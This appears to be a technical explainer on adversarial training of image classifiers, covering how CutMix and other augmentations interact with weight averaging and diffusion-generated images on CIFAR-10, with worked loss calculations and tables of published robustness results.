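# Data augmentation alongside generated images in adversarially robust training

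## Adversarial training, weight averaging and generated images: the parts of the recipe

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a neural network misclassify it. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack has changed. At every training step, the attack looks for the changes that raise the network's error most, within a fixed limit on their size. This needs far more data than ordinary training. A set of 50,000 photographs that is enough to train an ordinary classifier well is too small when the classifier must also give the same answer for every slightly changed version of each photograph.

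Two remedies for the shortage need no new photographs. One is to train a generative model on the existing 50,000 images, draw a million or more new images from it, and train the classifier on the original and generated images together. The other is data augmentation, which alters the existing images, for instance by cropping them, rotating them, or pasting a patch of one image onto another, as CutMix does. Either can raise robustness on its own, but it is much less clear whether augmentation is still worth using once generated images are added.

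Published results conflict on whether data augmentation helps when adversarial training also uses generated images. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) combined CutMix with generated images and called the two complementary. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used almost the same training pipeline with images from a better generator, and found no augmentation that beat plain cropping and flipping. Understanding how nearly the same recipe can produce both results requires knowing its parts.

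### The images, the networks and the size of the attack

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as horse and airplane. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images. SVHN consists of digits cropped from photos of house numbers, 73,257 for training and 26,032 for testing.

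The classifiers are wide residual networks, which are convolutional networks with shortcut connections between layers and more channels per layer than the original residual networks. The small one, WRN-28-10, has 28 layers, ten times the base width and 36 million parameters. The large one, WRN-70-16, has 267 million parameters. Size matters because a small network may lack the capacity to use all the extra data in a recipe.

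An attack needs a size limit, since otherwise it could simply replace a horse with an airplane. Two limits recur, both stated for colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1:

- ℓ∞ at 8/255. No single colour value may move by more than 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, but all 3,072 may move that far at once.
- ℓ2 at 128/255. The Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of its squares) may not exceed about 0.5. An attack could spend all of that on one colour value and move it by 128 steps, or spread it evenly, in which case each value moves by about 2.3 steps.

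Scores under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits are not comparable. Wang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 networks classify 70.69% of test images correctly under the ℓ∞ attack and 84.86% under the ℓ2 attack.

### The training objective

The formula behind adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on an image x, y for the correct label, L for the loss, and δ for the change that the attack adds to the image. Training then looks for

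min over θ of the average over (x, y) of { max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) }

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change that increases the loss most for a given image and the current weights. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the changed images. If the loss is small even at the inner maximum, no permitted change can make the network misclassify that image.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of this size, so training approximates it by projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss. Under the ℓ∞ limit it starts from a random permitted change and repeats

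δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the change and α is the step size. Take a single colour value of 120 on the scale from 0 to 255. With ε = 8 the attack may put it anywhere from 112 to 128. Suppose the random start has put it at 127, and the gradient there is positive, meaning that a brighter value would raise the loss. The attack ignores how large the gradient is, keeps only its sign, and adds a step of α = 2. That gives 129, which is outside the permitted range, so the clipping sets it back to 128. The other 3,071 values take their own steps at the same moment, each up or down according to its own gradient. Then the network processes the new image, and the next step begins from there.

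Training usually uses ten attack steps. With steps of 2, a colour value can cross its full allowed range of 16 units. For the ℓ2 limit, the attack moves along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks the total change whenever it exceeds the limit. After the attack, training treats the change as a constant and updates the weights as it would for any other image.

To test whether an approximate attack is good enough to train on, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several test images. The runs ended at many different altered images that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. The team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This conjecture has held up well as a guide to training but less well for measuring robustness, which is why measurement uses stronger attacks.

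### TRADES

Most of the recipes in question replace the plain loss with TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived by splitting the error under attack into two parts. The natural error counts images that the network gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error counts images that it gets right, but which lie so close to a decision boundary that a permitted change can push them across. TRADES has one term for each:

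CE(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

CE is the cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, computed here on the unchanged image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the network gives the same class probabilities for the changed image as for the original, and grows as the probabilities move further apart. Only the first term uses the label y, since the attack and the penalty compare the network's predictions for the two images.

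The weight β controls the balance between clean accuracy, the share of unattacked test images that the network gets right, and robust accuracy, the share it still gets right under the strongest attack tried. When Wang and colleagues raised β from 2 to 5 with a million generated images in the training set, clean accuracy fell from 92.46% to 91.12% and robust accuracy rose from 62.32% to 63.35%. Above 5, clean accuracy kept falling but robust accuracy stopped rising. TRADES gives a modest gain over the plain loss. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020), a WRN-28-10 reached 50.80% robust accuracy with the plain loss and 51.91% with TRADES. Many differences between augmentations are about that size or smaller.

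### How to measure robust accuracy

A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) re-tested 49 published networks without a random component. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 of the networks, and one defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%.

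Croce and Hein's test, AutoAttack (AA), runs four attacks with settings fixed in advance, so the results don't depend on how well someone tunes them. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes. The first tries to increase the cross-entropy loss. The second tries to increase a loss that stays the same when the network's raw outputs are multiplied by a constant. This matters because a very confident network can have cross-entropy gradients too close to zero to guide ordinary PGD. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries random square-shaped changes, keeping those that help. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. The result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might break more images, and Croce and Hein offered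 AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences.

DeepMind's papers mostly report accuracy under a different set of attacks, AA+MT. It consists of the two PGD versions from AutoAttack, with five restarts each, followed by MultiTargeted, which tries to push the image into particular wrong classes one after another. On CIFAR-10, the AA+MT and AutoAttack figures agree to within about a tenth of a point for the networks that Rebuffi and colleagues scored both ways. On CIFAR-100, AA+MT comes out 0.4 to 0.8 points higher, so comparing an AA+MT figure with an AutoAttack figure could hide a small effect of augmentation.

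### Robust overfitting

Training an ordinary image classifier for longer usually does no harm, but *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that adversarial training can go on too long. After a certain point, typically soon after the first cut in the learning rate, the robust loss keeps falling on the training images but rises on the test images. This is called robust overfitting. In a 400-epoch run by Wang and colleagues without generated data, the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 fell from 54.37% at its best epoch, the 91st, to 45.29% at its last. By then its robust accuracy was nearly 60 points higher on the training images than on the test images.

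The simple remedy for overfitting is early stopping, which means setting some training images aside, attacking them after every epoch, and keeping the weights that did best. The recipes here typically hold out 1,024 images and attack them with 40 steps of PGD. For some time nothing else improved on this. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) still reports that the conventional remedies for overfitting, including data augmentation, add nothing beyond early stopping. That summarizes the 2020 findings fairly, but it omits the effect of combining augmentation with weight averaging.

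Researchers still disagree about what causes robust overfitting. The most common explanation is that the training set is too small, and the effect of adding data fits this well. When Wang and colleagues added at least 500,000 generated images, robust accuracy at the best and last epochs differed by no more than 0.15 points.

### Weight averaging

Weight averaging (WA) keeps a second copy of the network's weights, θ', and after every training step moves it a little towards the current weights θ:

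θ' ← τθ' + (1 − τ)θ

Training itself never uses the copy. It continues from θ as before, and θ' replaces θ only when one tests the network.

The decay rate τ determines how far back the average reaches. The weights from k steps ago make up a share (1 − τ)τᵏ of the average, and its effective length is about 1/(1 − τ) steps. So τ = 0.995 averages over roughly the last 200 steps and τ = 0.999 over roughly the last 1,000. How much training that represents depends on the batch size, so τ is hard to interpret without it. Rebuffi and colleagues used 0.999 with batches of 512 when they trained on CIFAR-10 alone, which comes to about ten epochs, and 0.995 with batches of 1,024 when they added data, which comes to about four. Gowal and colleagues (2020) defined τ per 1,024 images and took its square root when they halved the batch.

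Gowal and colleagues (2020) were, to their knowledge, the first to study how weight averaging affects robustness. It raised robustness by 1.41 points on CIFAR-10 alone and by 0.73 points with 500,000 extra photographs from outside the dataset. One explanation is that the averaged network acts like a vote among many recent versions of the network, but only one network has to be run. Weight averaging does not eliminate robust overfitting, because overfitted weights gradually replace the good early ones in the average. It helps more when something else, such as certain augmentations, keeps robust accuracy from falling late in training.

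### From a diffusion model to a training batch

DeepMind split the Rebuffi preprint into two conference papers, *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021). Later recipes follow the second paper's procedure for using generated images, with small changes.

1. Train a diffusion model on the classifier's own training set. Such a model learns to remove noise from images, and when it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, it ends with a new image. The first recipes used DDPM, from 2020. Wang and colleagues switched to EDM, from 2022, which scores better on the usual measure of image quality, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). This compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better: 1.97 for EDM against 3.17 for DDPM when neither model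 receives a class label.
2. Draw the images and store them, before the classifier's adversarial training begins. A common number for CIFAR-10 is one million, or 100,000 per class.
3. Give each image a label. The CIFAR-10 DDPM draws images without regard to class, so Gowal and colleagues (2021) had a separate classifier label them. They had trained it in the ordinary, non-robust way, and it got 95.68% of the CIFAR-10 test images right. Wang and colleagues asked EDM for images of a given class and took the requested class as the label.
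4. Filter them, if at all. The DDPM set has no quality filter: its makers drew images until each class had enough. For their set of one million, Wang and colleagues drew five million, scored each with an ordinary classifier, and kept the top fifth in each class. For larger sets they kept everything. Their million-image set therefore differs from the larger ones in selection as well as in number.
5. Mix real and generated images in every batch, in a fixed proportion. The attack treats both kinds alike.

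If α is the share of real images, the last step amounts to minimising α times the adversarial loss on real images plus (1 − α) times the adversarial loss on generated ones. With α = 1, the recipe is adversarial training without generated images.

Generated images help even though the diffusion model has seen only the same 50,000 photographs. To investigate this, Rebuffi and colleagues took 10,000 images of each kind and found each one's nearest neighbour, in a neural network's feature space, among the training images, the test images and the other images of its own kind. The nearest neighbour of a CutMix image was a training image 84% of the time and a test image 4% of the time. For DDPM images the figures were 22% and 20%, so a DDPM image is about as likely to resemble a photograph the diffusion model has never seen as one it was trained on. Distance in feature space is a rough measure of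 likeness, but the contrast is large. This is a reason to expect generated images to help more than augmentation, though it doesn't settle whether adding augmentation to generated images helps further.

Mixing in generated images also reduces how often the network trains on each real image. In these papers an epoch means 50,000 images, whatever their source. With a real share of 0.3, that is 15,000 real images and 35,000 generated ones. Over 400 epochs the network trains on each real image about 120 times instead of 400, and on each of a million generated images about 14 times. It has much less opportunity to memorise any of them, and the late fall in robust accuracy disappears. Without generated images, CutMix helps largely by preventing this same fall, so any gain it adds when generated images are used must come from another effect.

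## How to apply an augmentation inside adversarial training

Adversarial training augments each image, then attacks the augmented image before the network learns from it.

1. Draw a batch of images with their labels. With generated images and a real share of 0.3, a batch of 1,024 holds about 307 real images and 717 generated ones.
2. Augment each image x to get a new image x'. If the augmentation combines several images, combine their labels in the same proportions to get a mixed label y'.
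3. Attack x', starting from a random permitted change. The size limit applies to the distance from x', not from the original photograph.
4. Compute the loss from the network's outputs on x' and on the attacked version of x', then update the weights.
5. Move the weight average a little towards the new weights.

For step 3, Rebuffi and colleagues took ten attack steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. They saw no significant difference from plain PGD with steps of 2/255, a quarter of the limit, so this detail is probably safe to vary. The choices in steps 2 and 4 need more care.

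### What each augmentation does to the image and its label

The settings below are for 32 × 32 images and come from the appendix of the conference paper by Rebuffi and colleagues. Several use a Beta distribution, which produces random numbers between 0 and 1. Its two parameters control how often the numbers fall near 0 or 1.

- Pad-and-crop. Add a border of 4 pixels on every side, which makes the image 40 × 40, and cut out a 32 × 32 square at random. There are 81 possible positions, and the picture shifts by at most 4 pixels in each direction. The common version, which Wang and colleagues used by default, also includes a left-to-right flip. The label stays the same.
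- Cutout. Pick a random point in the image and cover a 16 × 16 window around it with the dataset's mean colour. The window may hang over the edge, so it hides a quarter of the image at most, about a sixteenth when the point is in a corner, and about 19% on average. The label stays the same even if the window hides most of the object.
- MixUp. Draw a weight λ from Beta(0.2, 0.2) and blend two whole images pixel by pixel, x' = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂. Blend the labels with the same weights. With these parameters λ is usually close to 0 or 1, and in about two thirds of draws one image supplies more than 90% of the blend.
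- CutMix. Draw the patch's share of the image area from Beta(1, 1), which makes every share between 0 and 1 equally likely. Place a square window of that area around a random point, and fill it with the same window from a second image. A share of 0.25 gives a window 16 pixels wide, and a share of 0.5 gives one about 23 pixels wide. Each class gets a label weight equal to its image's share of the area.
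- RICAP. Pick a point in the square, with each coordinate drawn from Beta(0.3, 0.3), and split the square there into four rectangles. Fill each rectangle with a crop from a different image. If the point is 24 pixels from the left and 20 from the top, the rectangles contain 480, 160, 288 and 96 pixels, and the label weights are about 0.47, 0.16, 0.28 and 0.09. The point is often near an edge, so one or two images tend to fill most of the square.

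The CutMix window may also extend past the image's edge, which is easy to handle wrongly in code. A 16 × 16 window centred on a corner pastes only 64 pixels, covering a sixteenth of the image instead of a quarter. The labels should be mixed in proportion to the pixels actually pasted, as Nath (2021) does in *CutMix data augmentation for image classification*, a tutorial for the Keras library. Rebuffi and colleagues allow the overhang in their appendix but don't state whether they corrected the label for it. With their settings, the overhang reduces the average pasted share from 50% of the image to about 32%.

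### Augment first, then attack

One could also attack the original images first and augment the results. Rebuffi and colleagues tried both orders and found that augmenting first works significantly better, though they give no figures for the difference. They argue that a patch pasted after the attack destroys part of the perturbation, so the network trains against a weaker attack.

Applying an augmentation after the attack can weaken the attack, and how it does so depends on the augmentation. Pasting a 16 × 16 patch onto an attacked 32 × 32 image overwrites the changes to 768 of its 3,072 colour values. The attack computed the other 2,304 changes jointly with the lost ones for the complete image, so they may have little effect on the composite. MixUp weakens every change. In an even blend of two attacked images, each perturbation keeps only half its strength. If the attack is applied after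 the augmentation, it can use the full perturbation limit at every pixel, including those inside the patch and along its border.

The figures for both orders come from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, a study of which spatial frequencies robust networks rely on. They trained a ResNet-20, which is much smaller than the wide networks, on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs with a seven-step PGD attack and the usual limit of 8/255. They don't describe any weight averaging. The table gives test accuracy in percent without an attack, under 20-step PGD, and under the 20-step Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack.

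| Augmentation | Order | Clean | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.91 | 42.13 | 40.64 |
| MixUp | before the attack | 62.66 | 40.89 | 46.29 |
| MixUp | after the attack | 73.98 | 39.87 | 40.31 |
| Cutout | before the attack | 70.10 | 36.49 | 40.84 |
| Cutout | after the attack | 69.72 | 27.61 | 28.46 |
| CutMix | before the attack | 62.63 | 40.72 | 48.35 |
| CutMix | after the attack | 72.15 | 40.61 | 44.14 |

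Huang and colleagues conclude that augmenting before the attack gives more robustness and less clean accuracy. For Cutout, it clearly improves robustness, by almost nine points under PGD, without reducing clean accuracy. The robustness gain for MixUp is one point. For CutMix it is 0.11 points, too small to be meaningful, and clean accuracy drops by 9.5 points.

The large apparent advantage in the CW column from applying CutMix before the attack does not show robustness, because the same network classifies only 40.72% of images correctly under PGD.

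Under PGD, CutMix in either order does about as well as no augmentation. The MixUp and CutMix rows also differ from the first row in their loss, because training with mixed labels used binary cross-entropy. The study supports running the attack after the augmentation for Cutout, but it provides little evidence about the order for CutMix in a large network with weight averaging. The best evidence for that case is still Rebuffi and colleagues' comparison.

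### The TRADES loss for a mixed image

For augmented images, Rebuffi and colleagues adapt the TRADES loss to

CE(f(x'), y') + β · KL(f(x') ‖ f(x' + δ'))

where δ' is the permitted change δ that maximises KL(y' ‖ f(x' + δ)).

The first term is smallest when the network's probabilities on x' match the mixed label. Neither term requires the network to pick a single class.

The attack moves the prediction as far as possible from the mixed label y', rather than from the network's own prediction on the unattacked image as in standard TRADES. Maximising this distance is equivalent to maximising the cross-entropy against y', because the two differ only by the entropy of y', which the attack can't change. Rebuffi and colleagues took the idea from the 2020 paper by Gowal and colleagues, where it is called TRADES-XENT.

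The conference paper describes the attack in two ways. The appendix on augmentations gives the formula above, but the main description of the experiments has the attack maximise the divergence between the clean and attacked predictions, as in standard TRADES. The paper doesn't settle which is right, but the appendix is probably the better guide because it deals specifically with augmented images. Readers can check the training code in DeepMind's pipeline, which Gowal released in *Added jaxline pipeline to train adversarially robust models*. Its configuration is in the file jax/experiment.py.

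The two targets give nearly the same attack when the network's prediction on x' is already close to y'. They differ more when the network fails to detect the patch, because an attack on the prediction then concentrates on the main image, while an attack on the label still gives the patch its full weight. Before any change is added to x', the divergence from the network's own prediction is zero and so is its gradient, so an attack on the prediction needs random noise to start. An attack on the label generally has a nonzero gradient from the beginning.

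### A CutMix example with numbers

Pasting a 16 × 16 patch from a photograph of an airplane entirely inside a 32 × 32 photograph of a horse replaces 256 of its 1,024 pixels, so the label becomes 0.75 horse and 0.25 airplane. The label depends only on the patch's area, so airplane gets 0.25 even if the patch shows only sky.

Suppose that the network gives these probabilities before and after the attack, with the last column spread evenly over the eight remaining classes:

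| | Horse | Airplane | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed label y' | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Prediction on x' | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Prediction on x' + δ' | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The clean term is −0.75 ln 0.60 − 0.25 ln 0.30 = 0.684. With this mixed label, the term can't go below 0.562, its value when the prediction equals the label, whereas with an ordinary label it could fall to zero. A higher training loss under CutMix therefore doesn't mean that training is going badly.

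The attack may move all 3,072 colour values by up to 8/255, both in the horse and in the airplane patch. In this example, it raises the cross-entropy against the mixed label from 0.684 to −0.75 ln 0.30 − 0.25 ln 0.20 = 1.305. That number guides the attack but doesn't enter the training loss. The penalty instead compares the two predictions:

0.60 ln(0.60/0.30) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.20) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.50) = 0.377

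With β = 5 the penalty contributes 1.88, and the total loss for the image is about 2.57.

The mixed label also affects which mistakes increase the loss most. Suppose the attack can lower the probability of horse by 0.30. The cross-entropy against the mixed label becomes 1.03 if that probability moves to airplane, and 1.20 if it moves to the other classes. If the label were only "horse", both would give 1.20. So with CutMix, the attack increases the loss more by moving probability to a class in neither photograph, such as deer, than by moving it from one pasted class to the other.

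### Choices that arise only with generated images

When a batch contains both real and generated images, the position of the CutMix call in the code determines which images can be combined. In a batch that is 30% real, calling CutMix before the real and generated parts are joined mixes real images only with real ones, so 30% of the composites are entirely real. If the call comes afterwards and partners are random, about 9% of the composites are entirely real, 42% combine a real image with a generated one, and 49% are entirely generated. Real pixels average 30% of the total in both cases, but in the second case most of them appear next to generated ones, and the program can no longer weight the losses on real and generated images separately.

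An augmentation can also be applied to only the real images or only the generated ones. The network sees each real image far more often than each generated one, which is a reason to augment only the real images, since varying them should be more useful. However, nearly all the unpatched images would then be generated. Cropping and flipping raise fewer difficulties because they don't change the label or require a second image.

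The publications don't specify most of these details. Rebuffi and colleagues combined CutMix with DDPM images, and the setup appendix of their preprint gives the 3:7 mix of real and generated images and the labelling method, but no rule for choosing which images to mix. DeepMind's README, reproduced in *deepmind adversarial robustness*, explains how to load the million generated images and their stored labels, but not how to augment them. Wang and colleagues describe CutMix in one sentence, without patch sizes, a pairing rule or a loss for mixed labels.

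Wang and colleagues also built on an unofficial version of DeepMind's training code, Rade's *PyTorch Implementation of Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2021). Its example command for training with generated images leaves out CutMix. Two experiments reported as "CutMix with generated images" may therefore have differed in the pairing, the attack's target or the treatment of labels, so anyone reproducing either one would need to check these parts of the code before comparing scores.

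CutMix also spreads label errors over more images. About 4.3% of the labels on DeepMind's generated CIFAR-10 images are wrong if the classifier that assigned them was as accurate on those images as on test images, which is uncertain. When CutMix combines two such images, the chance that at least one label is wrong rises to about 8.4%, but each error affects only part of the combined label, so the average share of the label that is wrong stays at 4.3%. The effect could be much larger on CIFAR-100. The classifier that Wang and colleagues used to label images in their unconditional setup was right on 80.47% of test images. At the same accuracy on generated images, 35% of pairs would have at least one wrong label. Wang and colleagues kept only the images with the highest classifier scores, which should lower that figure.

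If the attack's target is the mixed label, a labelling error misdirects the attack as well as the clean term. Suppose the airplane patch is labelled "bird". The attack then increases the loss by lowering the probability of bird, which was probably low already, while lowering the probability of airplane does not directly increase the loss. If the target is the network's own prediction, the error affects only the clean term. This is an argument for the standard TRADES target when many generated labels are doubtful, though none of these papers tests it.

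Label smoothing softens the labels further by taking a small share s of each label and spreading it evenly over all the classes. With s = 0.1 and ten classes, the label in the example changes from 0.75 horse and 0.25 airplane to 0.685 horse and 0.235 airplane, with 0.01 for each of the other eight classes. This raises the lowest possible value of the clean term from 0.562 to 0.968. Smoothing before or after mixing gives the same label.

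Wang and colleagues used label smoothing with s = 0.1 throughout. With a million generated images, this raised robust accuracy from 62.83% to 63.35% and clean accuracy from 90.40% to 91.12%, compared with no smoothing. More smoothing lowered robust accuracy again, to 62.87% at s = 0.4. They chose s = 0.1 with cropping and flipping, which don't soften the labels. CutMix already softens them, so its best s may well be lower. Rebuffi and colleagues list no label smoothing in their setup, another difference between the two recipes.

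## CutMix and weight averaging on the original training images

In 2020, three groups tried to make adversarial training more robust with stronger data augmentation. With one small exception, nothing they tried did better than pad-and-crop with early stopping.

Rice, Wong and Kolter tested Cutout and MixUp in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Their standard CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% soon after the first learning rate cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Cutout and MixUp reduced this drop but did not raise the peak. Early stopping already keeps the weights from the peak, so reducing the later drop has no benefit when it is used.

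Gowal and colleagues (2020) accepted that result for Cutout and MixUp and tried other schemes. AutoAugment, RandAugment and AugMix (which blends several altered copies of one image) all scored below the 50.80% that pad-and-crop with flips reached. Only turning a random fifth of the images grey helped, adding 0.69 points. According to Rebuffi and colleagues, *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) also found no benefit from augmentation.

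Gowal and colleagues made these comparisons without weight averaging, although they studied it elsewhere in the same paper. Rebuffi and colleagues combined CutMix with weight averaging and got a different result.

### The gain from CutMix at each network size

Rebuffi and colleagues trained every network with TRADES for 400 epochs in batches of 512, and divided the learning rate by ten at about epoch 267. They averaged the weights with τ = 0.999. For each setting, they trained two networks with early stopping and reported the one that did better on the held-out images. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent, with robust accuracy measured under AA+MT at the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 are ordinary residual networks with far fewer channels per layer than the wide ones.

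| Network | Robust, pad-and-crop | Robust, CutMix | Change | Clean, pad-and-crop | Clean, CutMix | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.52 | 52.28 | +1.76 | 83.12 | 80.57 | −2.55 |
| ResNet-34 | 52.52 | 54.80 | +2.28 | 84.68 | 83.35 | −1.33 |
| WRN-28-10 | 54.44 | 57.50 | +3.06 | 84.32 | 86.09 | +1.77 |
| WRN-34-10 | 55.13 | 58.09 | +2.96 | 84.89 | 86.18 | +1.29 |
| WRN-34-20 | 55.69 | 59.25 | +3.56 | 85.80 | 87.80 | +2.00 |
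| WRN-70-16 | 57.17 | 60.07 | +2.90 | 86.02 | 87.25 | +1.23 |

CutMix raises robust accuracy at every model size. A WRN-28-10 trained with CutMix does slightly better than a WRN-70-16, which has more than seven times as many parameters, trained with pad-and-crop. CutMix also helps under the ℓ2 limit and on CIFAR-100, and gives a smaller gain on SVHN.

These gains are very unlikely to be due to chance. In their preprint, Rebuffi and colleagues trained the WRN-28-10 ten times with each augmentation, getting 54.44 ± 0.39% with pad-and-crop and 57.50 ± 0.24% with CutMix. The gap is nearly eight times the larger standard deviation. They did not repeat the other sizes in this way, but six gains in the same direction leave little doubt that the effect is positive.

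Clean accuracy improves by one to two points on the wide networks, but the ResNet-18 loses 2.55 points while gaining 1.76 points of robustness. Rebuffi and colleagues don't discuss this loss. A lack of capacity would explain it, since a CutMix image contains parts of two objects and the network must also classify it correctly under attack. Testing CutMix on a ResNet-18 to save computing time is therefore likely to give a less favourable result than testing it on a wide network.

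Pad-and-crop is itself a valuable augmentation. A WRN-28-10 with weight averaging and no augmentation reaches only 49.74%. Adding pad-and-crop raises this by 4.70 points, which is more than the further gain from replacing pad-and-crop with CutMix.

### Why the gain appears only with weight averaging

Without weight averaging, CutMix is about a point worse than pad-and-crop, although it is three points better with averaging. A WRN-28-10 trained with pad-and-crop and no averaging reaches 53.66%. Rebuffi and colleagues give the corresponding CutMix figure only indirectly. They report that an ensemble of two CutMix networks reaches 56.35%, which is 3.82 points above a single one and implies 52.53% for the single network. The 2020 results were probably correct for the training recipes of the time.

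Rebuffi and colleagues explain the reversal by an argument in three steps:

1. CutMix stops robust accuracy from falling late in training.
2. The late versions of the network ("snapshots") are therefore about equally good, but they fail on different images.
3. Averaging the weights of these snapshots has roughly the same effect as averaging their predictions, which corrects many of the errors that only a few of them make.

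Pad-and-crop fails at step 1, so its average loses part of what it gains from combining different networks.

#### Does robust accuracy stay flat?

For step 1, Rebuffi and colleagues measured robust accuracy on the test images throughout training, using 40-step PGD attacks. With pad-and-crop, robust accuracy starts to fall immediately after the learning rate drops. It also falls with Cutout. It doesn't fall with CutMix or MixUp, but MixUp levels off at a lower value than CutMix.

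If the argument is right, weight averaging should help most where accuracy stays flat. The next table combines figures from the conference paper and from the appendix of the workshop version, where Rebuffi and colleagues varied each augmentation's settings. All the figures are for a WRN-28-10 under AA+MT.

| Augmentation | Late fall in robust accuracy | Gain from weight averaging (points) |
|---|---|---|
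| None | not reported | 7.47 |
| Pad-and-crop | yes | 0.78 |
| Cutout | yes | 2.05 |
| CutMix (fixed patch size) | no | 3.14 |
| MixUp | no | up to 5.79 |

The last four rows fit the argument well, but the first does not. A network trained on the same 50,000 images without even a random crop should overfit the most, yet averaging raises its score from 42.27% to 49.74%.

Averaging probably also helps early in training, when the high learning rate makes the weights jump around from step to step. It cancels much of this movement, as a lower learning rate would. Gowal and colleagues (2020) saw averaged weights reach about 50% robust accuracy under PGD early in training, long before the unaveraged ones. A network without augmentation could benefit from this before it starts to overfit, and early stopping would then keep the early average. If so, ensembling explains why CutMix gains more from averaging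 than pad-and-crop does, but it doesn't explain the full benefit of averaging.

#### Do the snapshots fail on different images?

To test step 2, Rebuffi and colleagues took three snapshots from one CutMix run without weight averaging and recorded which of the 10,000 test images each classified correctly under attack. The snapshots classified nearly the same number of images correctly, but each one misclassified, on average, 888 images that the other two both got right.

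That is a lot of disagreement within a single run, but combining the snapshots gains fewer than 888 images. If the three snapshots vote on an image where only one fails, the two that withstand the attack outvote it. This gains 888 images compared with an average snapshot. But the vote may also lose images that only one snapshot gets right, because the other two can outvote it. Rebuffi and colleagues don't report how many such images there are. If there were 600 per snapshot, the vote would still gain at least 288 images, or 2.9 points.

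They also give no matching count for pad-and-crop. Snapshots trained with pad-and-crop may disagree just as much as those trained with CutMix, in which case CutMix would help only by keeping the snapshots equally good. However, their experiment with separately trained networks gives some evidence that CutMix also increases disagreement.

#### Two networks against one average

In that experiment they trained two WRN-28-10 networks independently and averaged their predictions. With pad-and-crop, the pair reached 55.69%, compared with 54.44% for one network. With CutMix, it reached 56.35%, a gain of 3.82 points over one network. They conclude that CutMix makes separate runs more diverse.

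The two gains are measured differently. The pad-and-crop gain is counted from 54.44%, the figure with weight averaging, while the CutMix gain implies a single network without it. If the pad-and-crop pair also had no weight averaging, its gain should be counted from 53.66%, which makes it 2.03 points instead of 1.25. CutMix would still gain more, but by less than in the published comparison.

A different comparison of the same figures supports the argument more directly:

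| Augmentation | One network, no averaging | Two networks, predictions averaged | One network, weights averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop | 53.66 | 55.69 | 54.44 |
| CutMix | 52.53 | 56.35 | 57.50 |

Two separate networks do better than the weight average of one run when training uses pad-and-crop, but worse when it uses CutMix. This would be expected if a CutMix run produces many good snapshots to average, while the snapshots from a pad-and-crop run get worse as training continues. The weight average also takes less compute, since it needs only one training run and one network at test time.

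#### Is averaging weights like averaging predictions?

Step 3 holds exactly if the network's output is a linear function of its weights over the region that the snapshots cover. Then, for three snapshots,

f(x; (θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃)/3) = (f(x; θ₁) + f(x; θ₂) + f(x; θ₃))/3

and for an exponential average the same holds with unequal shares. Rebuffi and colleagues justify this by noting that adversarially trained networks tend to be locally linear. This is the weakest part of the argument. The property that researchers usually mean by local linearity concerns small changes to the image, whereas the formula requires linearity in the weights. Snapshots taken close together after the learning rate has dropped may be similar enough for the approximation to work, but Rebuffi and colleagues did not compare a weight average with an average of the same snapshots' predictions. That would have been a direct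 test.

### How long an average each augmentation allows

Varying the decay rate τ, which sets the length of the average, is another test. Lengthening the average should keep helping with CutMix, where old and new snapshots are equally good, but with pad-and-crop it should help at first and then do harm.

Rebuffi and colleagues varied τ from 0.9 to 0.999. Pad-and-crop did best at τ = 0.9925 and got worse at higher values. CutMix did best at 0.999, the highest value they tried, so its optimum may be higher. At these settings, the weight average covers about 1.4 epochs for pad-and-crop and about ten for CutMix.

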